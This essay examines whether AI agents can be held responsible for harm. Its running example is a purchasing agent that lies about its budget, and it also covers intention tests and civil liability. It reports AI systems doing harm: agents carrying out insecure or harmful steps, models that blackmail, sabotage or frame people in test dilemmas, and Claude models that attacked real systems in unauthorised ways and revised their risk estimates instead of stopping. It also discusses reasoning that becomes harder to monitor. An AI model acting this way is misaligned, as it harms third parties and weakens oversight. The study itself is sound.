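The agents' written reasoning suggests that they failed in different ways. GPT-4.1 quoted the death threat and then worked out where to click, with no sign that it had considered whether to post the text, which looks like a failure of receptivity. In the task about confidential files, o4-mini seems to have failed in reactivity, because it wrote that the requested permissions were insecure and suggested safer ones, then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 called the partition unsafe and unrealistic but wrote that it should proceed as requested. A user's request is also a reason, so this agent may have responded to reasons but given one of them far too much weight.

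The researchers also told the agents to pause before each step and reflect on whether to proceed. Blind intentions fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. These agents could apparently recognise many of the reasons once told to look for them. We would call a person who needed such a reminder careless, and carelessness is usually no excuse. An investigator should therefore test the purchasing agent with and without the reminder before concluding that it is blind to the seller's loss.

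### Training a model on reasons

A reminder works only while it is in the prompt. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to get a more lasting effect through training. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could protect itself or its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

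The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the assistant was more likely to reason explicitly about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets showed the right behaviour, and the difference in results was similar when the sets were the same size, so the reasoning seems to have caused the larger drop.

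Next, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Just 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, the same result as 85 million tokens of the original dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. Because it had practised advising other people rather than refusing to commit blackmail, it must have learned something fairly general.

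The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

These results suggest that a model can learn to respond to reasons in situations unlike its training. But the model may instead have learned to play a character who doesn't do such things. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Before any of this training, Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage research if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI's name is not a reason to sabotage research, so the model failed the equivalent of the logo test.

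A low rate of misbehaviour does not show which of the two explanations is right, because an agent that never bluffs, whatever the circumstances, would also have a low rate. If the firm retrained the purchasing agent in this way, the investigator would have to repeat all the trials, including the one in which $90,000 really is the limit.

### Whether the mechanism is the agent's own

A mechanism that responds well to reasons gives an agent guidance control only if the mechanism is the agent's own. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent makes a mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it. Cyr explains that this requires the agent to see that its choices affect the world, to accept that others may fairly resent or thank it for what it does, and to base this view of itself appropriately on the evidence.

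The purchasing agent might satisfy the first part, since it may well represent the effect of its messages on the price. The second is harder to establish because a model can easily produce "I take full responsibility", and developers can train it to do so. The third is the most doubtful, because such training could give the model a view of itself that isn't based on evidence about what it is like. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This suggests that a model can learn a description of a responsible character without fully applying it to itself.

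Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument raises a deeper problem, since it would apply even if the agent did take responsibility. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets it out. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each of four cases he meets the leading compatibilist conditions for responsibility, including a mechanism that responds to reasons:

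1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates. This makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not intervene later.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case, and neither is anyone else whose decisions have deterministic causes beyond their control.

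AI systems closely resemble the first three cases. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity while it is running, much as the neuroscientists do with their button. Developers create the model and train it to reason in ways they have chosen, which combines the second and third cases. Anthropic has Claude rewrite its training examples to fit a document about its values, a process far more deliberate than most people's upbringing.

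### Replies to the manipulation argument

Compatibilists can reply that manipulation differs from ordinary determinism in a relevant way (a "soft-line" reply), or that Plum is responsible even when manipulated (a "hard-line" reply).

Buckareff takes the soft line on the button case. He compares it to an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which your body moves as you intended, but only because a neurophysiologist read your intentions and decided to produce the movements. Buckareff argues that Plum's decision likewise depends on the intentions of other people who have the power to ensure the result, so it is not an exercise of Plum's own agency. Under ordinary determinism, decisions do not depend on other people in this way.

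This reply would cover an engineer who adjusted the purchasing agent's internal activity during the negotiation to make it lie, but it doesn't cover training, because the developers finished their work before the negotiation began. None of them had to decide anything for the false sentence to reach the seller. Pereboom could also drop the first case and start his argument from the second.

Another soft-line reply is that the agent's history matters. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) uses Alfred Mele's account of autonomy to argue that robots would lack autonomy because of their history, even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires. This reply does apply to training, and it excuses the purchasing agent.

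But it is hard to say what is wrong with the agent's history. Training, unlike hypnosis, might not override any earlier values. Children don't choose the values they grow up with either. It also isn't obvious that the developers' intent matters, since Pereboom argues that Plum would be no more responsible if the manipulator were a machine that had come into existence by chance.

The same difficulty is easier to see with companies. List compares AI systems to corporations and cites Kendy Hess's argument that corporations act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms and are morally responsible for what they do. Founders design a company and write its purposes into its charter, but few people would excuse the company's fraud on those grounds. A defender of the history-based reply could say that a company, unlike a language model, contains people who can question its purposes. That difference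 is real, but it lies in the company's present abilities rather than its origins.

Michael McKenna has defended the hard-line reply, which reverses Pereboom's argument. If an ordinary person in a deterministic world is responsible, and no difference between the cases matters, then Plum is responsible in all four. Most people will find this hard to accept in the case where neuroscientists have just pressed the button. It is easier to accept for a trained AI system, because nobody intervenes at the last moment or overrides an earlier self.

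The hard-line reply therefore seems the best of these for a trained system, and it implies that having been trained is not in itself an excuse. The purchasing agent may still not be responsible, because responsibility also requires the capacities that Plum has in every version of the story, such as the ability to understand why killing someone is wrong.

### Moral cognition

According to List, an agent needs a capacity for moral cognition, such as understanding why an act is wrong, to be morally responsible but not to have free will. In his account, free will is a descriptive notion that helps to explain behaviour, while moral responsibility is normative.

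Guidance control already requires some moral cognition, because a receptive mechanism must recognise some moral reasons, but it doesn't require the agent to act on them. Suppose the purchasing agent could explain very well why deception is wrong, yet stopped lying only when the contract was at risk. We would take this as a sign of dishonesty in a person. But a language model might give the explanation without understanding it, because its training text contains many discussions of lying. Evidence that moral reasons affect what the agent does is therefore more important for an AI system than for a person, whose understanding we usually take for granted.

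The 30-point drop in false ceilings is evidence of that kind, but an agent could produce it by following a rule against false statements. To find out whether the agent understands the point of the rule, the investigator could look for statements that are true but misleading. For example, the agent might write "our last licence budget was $90,000" when it knows the current one is $120,000. If sentences like this replace the lies, the agent has learned to avoid falsehoods without recognising what is wrong with misleading the seller.

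The investigator could also run negotiations in which both sides have agreed beforehand that bluffing is allowed, so the seller would have little reason to complain about it. An agent that bluffed freely under those rules, but avoided both lies and misleading truths with a seller who trusted its figures, would show something much closer to the moral cognition List has in mind.

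## Establishing what the system intended and what it knew

An AI agent can choose an act without intending all of its effects, just as someone who has a tooth pulled expects pain but does not go to the dentist for it. The purchasing agent's message lowered the price, gave the seller a false belief about the firm's budget, and left the seller with $30,000 less than it might have earned. Whether the agent meant to mislead the seller depends on whether it wrote the message partly to create that false belief, and whether it knew, when it wrote "$90,000", that its real limit was $120,000.

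### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome of its action. The agent intended the outcome if guaranteeing that some other action would also bring it about would have made that other action just as good for the agent.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would want to start the fire just as much, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he foresaw that he would.

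In symbols, the agent intended the outcome O of its action a if there is an alternative a′ such that

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O as a would have left it),

where U is how good the agent expects the result to be. Suppose the purchasing agent cares only about the firm's savings, and counts the risk of being caught in a lie as a cost of $2,000. It expects the lie to save $30,000, which makes the lie worth $28,000, and it expects the truth to save nothing. If the price were going to be $90,000 either way, the truth would be worth $30,000, so the agent intended the low price. If the seller were instead certain to lose $30,000 through some unrelated misfortune, the truth would still be worth nothing. The agent did not intend the seller's loss.

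The test also covers means. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes. The robot could skip any of these steps if it were going to happen anyway, so it intends all of them, including staying switched on, which nobody asked for. Likewise, if the negotiating agent expects the price to fall *because* the seller believes the limit is $90,000, it intends the seller to hold that false belief as a means to the lower price, rather than merely causing it as a side effect.

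Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on what the agent believed. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because he did not know who it was.

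### Several reasons at once

The simple test fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs. Suppose Alice gives $100 to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and each benefit is worth $60 to her. No single benefit would be enough to make her give, but together they make giving worth $180 − $100 = $80. If she were going to get the tax deduction anyway, keeping her money would be worth $60, so she would still give. The simple test therefore wrongly implies that she did not intend to get the deduction.

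Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good. Any two of Alice's benefits are enough, since together they are worth $120. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend it, because dropping it from a set never affects the result and so it is never part of a smallest set.

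A further refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal never arrives but the submarine wanders into a minefield by chance, the spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it. Similarly, if a seller was going to cut its price to $90,000 whatever the purchasing agent wrote, the agent did not intentionally cause that discount, even if it sent the seller the same false sentence it sent everyone else.

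### Inferring intention from behaviour

An investigator usually doesn't know what an agent believes or how much it values each result. Ward and colleagues offer a second version of the test that doesn't require this information. The investigator actually fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent behaves differently. They prove that this behavioural version gives the same answers as the belief-based one under two conditions. The agent must do what is best for its goals however the investigator changes the environment, and it must switch from its original action to the alternative when the two are equally good.

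The researchers demonstrated the behavioural version on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, so the results are now of historical interest. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

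The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting if the user mentioned bananas first and continued if the user mentioned apples instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and then towards "banana". By the behavioural test, it intended the user to say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

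The test gave a misleading result in another case. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which named the explosive, may have done more than guarantee the outcome, either by making GPT-4 recognise what it was translating or by leading it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

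Each of these demonstrations is a single dialogue, with no count of how often the same result occurs. Since small changes in wording can alter what a model writes, the ambulance result could be partly an accident. The evidence is firmer for a simpler system that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin directly in front of the system, it carried on to the end as before, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A system trained with coins in many places did change course.

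### Affecting something and bringing it about

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which used smallest sets to handle the case of a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb even to kill just one of them. The paper distinguishes intending to *affect* something from intending to *bring about* a particular result. For example, a doctor operates on a lung cancer patient who has no other hope, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

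Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the result an agent intended to bring about as the one it likes best among those it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues disagree. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a small chance that the seller is desperate and will accept $80,000 whatever anyone says. Under the older definition, the agent told its lie to bring about a price of $80,000, which the lie could not affect, and did not intend the $90,000 it was trying to get. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge part of the problem, noting that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot rather than intends to.

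Their paper is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the person who sets up the problem. That person has to choose, for example, what to compare the act with. They describe a man who picks a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because the money comes either way. For the purchasing agent, the natural comparison is with an honest answer. If the investigator compared the lie with walking away from the deal, getting the licences would also count as a reason for lying.

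Another choice is how finely to divide the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate outcomes, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If they are a single outcome, the same person intends the death. The seller's loss raises the same difficulty, because the $30,000 the seller did not receive is the $30,000 the firm saved. The calculation above treated them as two outcomes, which makes the loss a side effect. That seems fair for an agent that would have accepted a subsidy from a third party just as readily, but the seller could reasonably feel that the distinction is only a matter of bookkeeping.

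Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. An agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is how much more likely its action made that outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was burdensome. Someone who diverts an ordinary trolley from five people to one can be highly blameworthy for the one death without intending it. If the purchasing agent were certain that a filter would have changed an honest figure to "$90,000" anyway, its blameworthiness for the seller reading that figure would be zero, even though it plainly intended this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result but add that nobody is ever quite certain that a backup would work. Anyone moved by Frankfurt's example will think the measure leaves something out.

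### Foreseen side effects

The law often holds people responsible for side effects they knew would happen. The usual example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. They may not want to kill the passengers, but they know the explosion will almost certainly do so. Lawyers call this oblique intent, as opposed to direct intent, and it can be enough for murder. Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only direct intent.

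Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, covers both, and expects side effects to be the more common problem, because an algorithm may pursue one result carelessly without aiming at any harm. Ashton starts with what a system needs before it can intend anything. It must have actions to choose from, a model of its own for predicting their results, and a preference for some states of the world over others. Ashton then draws a list of requirements for a definition from the law:

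- What matters is what the agent foresaw, rather than what a reasonable person would have foreseen.
- An agent can intend an unlikely result. An assassin who tries a very long shot and hits has still intended to kill.
- Intention does not depend on success, so a bomb that fails to explode changes nothing about what the bomber intended.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
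- The intention must exist at the time of the act.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect is almost certain to follow from the action, or almost certain to follow if the agent gets what it wants. The second condition covers cases such as a bomb with a 10% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if the plan works. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), extends definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's to cover side effects, without requiring anyone to know how much the agent values each result.

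Suppose the seller has told the purchasing agent that it needs $110,000 to cover its costs. At $90,000, the seller is certain to lose $20,000. Even if the bluff has only a 60% chance of working, the agent obliquely intends that loss, provided it understood what the seller said.

Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is less successful. An agent directly intends a result if it wanted that result, but also if it could have done something that it expected to be less likely to cause it. Bob could have left his garage alone, which would have been much safer for Alice's car, so by this second clause he directly intended to destroy the car. Ashton defends the clause by pointing out that courts routinely infer aims from actions, for instance when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. It is sensible to treat actions as evidence of an aim, but including the clause in the definition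 makes nearly every avoidable side effect directly intended, which leaves few cases that only the separate definition of oblique intent covers.

### When the discount is guaranteed

An investigator can guarantee the discount to test whether the purchasing agent gave a false budget ceiling in order to get it. The seller says at the start that the price will be $90,000 whatever the buyer's budget is, then asks about the budget for its records. Without that question, the agent might say nothing false only because the subject never came up. Suppose the agent gives the false ceiling in 8 of 100 runs with the guarantee and 70 of 100 without it.

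The 62-point fall is far larger than the margin of error of about 10 points. By the behavioural test, the agent used most of the false ceilings to get the discount. The remaining 8 might come from habit, from runs in which the agent did not believe the guarantee, or from an attempt to get the price even lower.

As in the translation case, the agent may have learned something else from the guarantee. A seller who gives everyone a discount sounds generous, and perhaps the agent is more honest with generous people. The investigator could check this with a seller who offers free installation to every buyer but leaves the price open. If the false ceiling still appears in about 70 runs, the seller's generosity isn't the explanation.

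If the count had stayed at 70, that would not necessarily have shown that the agent didn't intend to deceive, because of the condition about ties. An agent that sees nothing wrong with lying has no reason to stop when the lie becomes useless, since telling the truth is then only equally good. The behavioural test can therefore miss the intentions of the least scrupulous agents. A small reward for honesty would break the tie. For example, the seller might explain that it uses the budget figure to choose which support plan to include, so an accurate answer gets the firm a better plan.

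The same method can show whether the agent aimed at the seller's false belief. In another set of runs, the seller mentions that a broker has already told it that the firm cannot exceed $90,000. If the agent writes the false sentence much less often in these runs, and doesn't correct the broker's mistake either, then it intended the seller to believe the figure. The investigator has to read the whole conversation, because a count of false sentences alone would make the agent look more honest when the broker had simply given the seller the false figure first.

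An intention to harm the seller is harder to test for. The investigator could have the seller mention that it is certain to lose $30,000 elsewhere. If the count stays near 70, the agent probably did not intend to hurt the seller. If the count falls, there are two opposite explanations, because the agent may have got the harm it wanted or may have taken pity on the seller.

### Written reasoning

Counts like these are evidence of what the agent was aiming at, but weaker evidence of what it knew. A finding of deceit requires both, since someone who misstates their own budget by mistake has not lied. Nobody can open a language model and look up what it considered certain, so investigators rely on the reasoning it writes before it acts, its answers to questions, and readings of its internal activity. Ashton expected knowledge to be the easy part with algorithms, because their judgements of what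 will happen are "presumably perfectly observable", but this has proved too hopeful for language models.

Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, can reveal what a model intended. If the purchasing agent had written "my limit is $120,000, but $90,000 should bring them down", there would be little dispute about its intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the training of reasoning models rewards the final answer and does not directly grade the steps before it. The steps might therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) gave a further reason to trust written reasoning. It reported that models had difficulty shaping their reasoning even when asked to, which would also make it hard for them to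 hide anything there.

The reasoning can still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. FirstPrinciples, a science website, gives the example of Claude adding 36 and 59. Claude may explain that it added the ones and carried the 1, the textbook method, while internally using shortcuts and approximate pattern matching. FirstPrinciples calls this "guesswork", which seems too harsh for a method that gets the right answer, but the explanation is still inaccurate. People also describe the textbook method after doing a sum another way.

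More recent results make the reasoning look less dependable than it did in March. In November, OpenAI examined how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Better text prediction in the first stage of training improved unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve control over what models write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models are solving harder problems without writing out the steps, so their visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what they have worked out. Writing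 as lawyers, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

Training may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces one's uncertainty about the output:

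I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning),

where H is uncertainty in bits. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved in every case. It also helped with models that had not had this problem.

However, reasoning can predict the output and still be false. If the purchasing agent wrote "our limit is $90,000, so I will tell them that", a reader could predict the message and conclude that the agent had made an honest mistake, even if it knew the real limit. Incriminating reasoning therefore deserves more weight than innocent reasoning. A model has little to gain from falsely writing that it knows the real limit and will conceal it, but it can easily leave that knowledge out.

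### Models that believed they were in a simulation

Four incidents show how far stated beliefs can mislead. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

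Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models had repeatedly written. After a closer look, Anthropic regretted inferring Claude's beliefs solely from Claude's statements about them.

Most of the detailed evidence concerns one model, Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed each piece of information the model had received during the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, so the model was able to read the evidence correctly. During the incident, however, it clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it treated what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the systems were real.

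The researchers then reran the model from points partway through the incident, with altered evidence. This resembles the test of Ward and colleagues, except that it changes a belief instead of guaranteeing an outcome. When the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. If the model had accepted the plan because it believed it was in a simulation, doubting that belief should have lowered this rate more.

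The belief also affected what the model did. When a line of output stated that the target was live on the public internet, the model never carried out the plan by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Strong suspicion without that certainty did not stop it. In a person we might call this wilful blindness, which Ashton notes courts have sometimes treated as equivalent to knowledge. But wilful blindness involves deliberately avoiding the truth, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

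Asking the model did not establish what it knew, because its answers varied with when and how the researchers asked. They paused the record of the incident at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had chosen its plan, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of its answers, but later in the run it hardly ever did. In one comparison, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model gave a chance of harm such as 10% and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually changed its estimate rather than its plan. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing.

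Not every model failed this way. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Its mistake was about permission rather than whether the target was real, a difference that an investigator will miss by asking only whether a system "knew what it was doing".

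Anthropic also examined the models with tools that translate internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 sometimes wrote with more confidence than its internal state reflected. The tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic took a finding seriously only when two of them agreed. It most trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. That experience may make them easier to interpret, but it is hardly a reason to think them more truthful, given how readily the answers changed with the question. Anthropic's decision to put more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate seems sounder.

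### Whether the purchasing agent knew its limit

The purchasing agent's instructions contained the real limit, but the Mythos 5 case shows that a system can have information in view without using it. Asking the agent for its limit just before it writes to the seller would help only a little, because the question might prompt it to check instructions it would not otherwise have consulted at that moment. A probe might find the figure $120,000 in the agent's internal activity, but that would not show that the figure influenced the message.

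A better approach is to change the real limit and see whether the false one changes with it. The original claim of $90,000 is three-quarters of the real limit of $120,000. Suppose the agent usually claims a limit of $120,000 when the firm raises the real one to $160,000, and about $75,000 when the firm lowers it to $100,000. The agent must then be calculating the false limit from the real one, so it was using the real limit when it wrote the message. A stock phrase would not change with the limit in this way, and neither would an honest mistake about the budget, unless it was off by the same fraction every time.

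The agent could still be applying a rule such as "open at three-quarters" without grasping that "we cannot exceed" makes the sentence false. To rule this out, the investigator can use Anthropic's method and show a fresh copy of the agent a negotiation in which another buyer, whose limit is $100,000, writes that it cannot exceed $75,000. If the copy reliably identifies that statement as false, the agent has the understanding needed to recognise its own false statement. It might still fail to apply that understanding while negotiating, as Mythos 5 did with its evidence, so the investigator should also ask the agent whether its statement is false during its own runs, right after the message, and compare the answers.

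## Assigning civil liability for what the system did

The seller may be able to claim against the firm without proving that the purchasing agent knew its real limit, which could take hundreds of test runs. Civil law, which covers disputes between private parties, offers the seller four main routes: the contract itself, the rules on people who act for others, negligence and product liability. Most of these claims depend on whose message it was and how careful the firm had been, not on what went on inside the model.

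### Contracts made by electronic agents

The firm is bound by the price its software agreed to. In the United States, the basis for this is the E-SIGN Act of 2000. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing the action at the time, which seems broad enough to cover today's AI agents. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect just because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did.

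This works because contract law judges agreement by outward appearances. Gervais and Nay illustrate this in *The Phantom Agent* with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person. The same approach disposes of the argument that a language model's sentences are literally meaningless, because a court would ask how a reasonable seller would have understood "we cannot exceed $90,000".

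The seller could still try to cancel the contract over the false statement. American courts generally allow this if a party agreed because of an important misstatement by the other side and was justified in relying on it. The misstatement can be an honest mistake, so the seller would not have to show that the agent lied, but it would have to show that it was justified in believing a figure given while haggling. The firm would reply that buyers routinely understate what they can pay, and the seller would answer that "cannot exceed" is a statement of fact rather than an offer. Either side could win, but an investigator's findings about the model's beliefs would hardly affect the outcome.

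### Acts within the agent's authority

Cancelling the deal would return the licences but would not compensate the seller for a lower price. To recover that loss, the seller needs to hold the firm responsible for the false statement. Agency law makes a principal responsible for what an agent does with actual authority, which the principal gave it, or apparent authority, which the principal's words or conduct led others reasonably to believe it had. These rules developed for human agents, so lawyers apply them to software by analogy.

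The analogy fits the purchasing agent well, because it made the false statement during a negotiation the firm had authorised. Gervais and Nay cite the rule that a principal is liable for misrepresentations by an agent acting with apparent authority. Under that rule, the firm would be liable if a human buyer had told the same lie, even if nobody had asked for it. If the purchasing agent had instead agreed to pay $130,000, it would have exceeded its actual authority, but the seller could not have seen that limit. The firm would probably have to pay if it had presented the system as its buyer.

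Gervais and Nay conclude that a system that invents its own tactics can still count as acting for the firm, since a principal who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. The firm might object that such a system is too independent, but their conclusion seems fair here because the firm could have tested the system beforehand and the seller could not.

The seller may have lost less than the full $30,000, because an honest buyer might also have bargained the price down. If the seller's records show that similar customers paid $104,000 on average, the lie cost the seller about $14,000.

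A recent appeal also concerned who is acting when an AI agent does something for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers themselves.

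In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary order that had barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user, not the assistant, was accessing Amazon. A judge had asked during the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia, but the court did not have to answer that question to decide the appeal. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

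By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent's messages are the firm's. But the ruling covers only "access" under computer-crime law, as McCarthy (2026) emphasises in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud, for what its assistant does. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the legal scholar Eric Goldman adds that a software provider that does more to help its users could at some point count in law as the one acting.

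### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the seller has to show that the firm itself failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss. Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards like this one because such standards apply whatever the software did or did not intend. They hold that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. People would also be liable for training or supervising a system badly, much as employers are for badly trained staff.

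What counts as reasonable care depends partly on what care would have cost. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to skip a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Having an employee read the purchasing agent's messages might cost $100 per deal. If 70% of negotiations would otherwise contain a false ceiling that costs the seller $14,000, the expected loss is 0.7 × $14,000 = $9,800. The firm should have had somebody read the messages, or at least told the agent not to misstate its budget.

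The seller faces a further obstacle, because courts compensate injury and damaged property much more readily than lost income. The seller would probably have to sue for negligent misrepresentation. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) lists what this requires: false information given in the course of business to guide someone else, a lack of reasonable care, justified reliance and a resulting loss. A buyer's statement about its own budget fits the first requirement poorly, because it is meant to persuade the seller rather than guide it.

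In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, but he had to apply before the flight. The airline refused the discount and described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot's answer as a negligent misrepresentation by the airline and ordered it to pay $812.02. The tribunal wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static web page or a chatbot.

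*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar ruling in Germany. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Neither Air Canada nor Google had to have intended the error to be held liable.

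Foreseeability will be the hardest part of many negligence claims to prove. A developer may say that nobody could have predicted the exact steps that led an AI agent to cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that this defense misallocates responsibility. Yao agrees that a general kind of failure can be foreseeable even if the particular one is not, but points out that this does not settle how to divide the blame between user and developer. In the purchasing agent's case, the general kind is enough to show that the firm should have taken some care, because a firm that sends software to haggle and tells it only to pay as little as possible can expect some bluffing.

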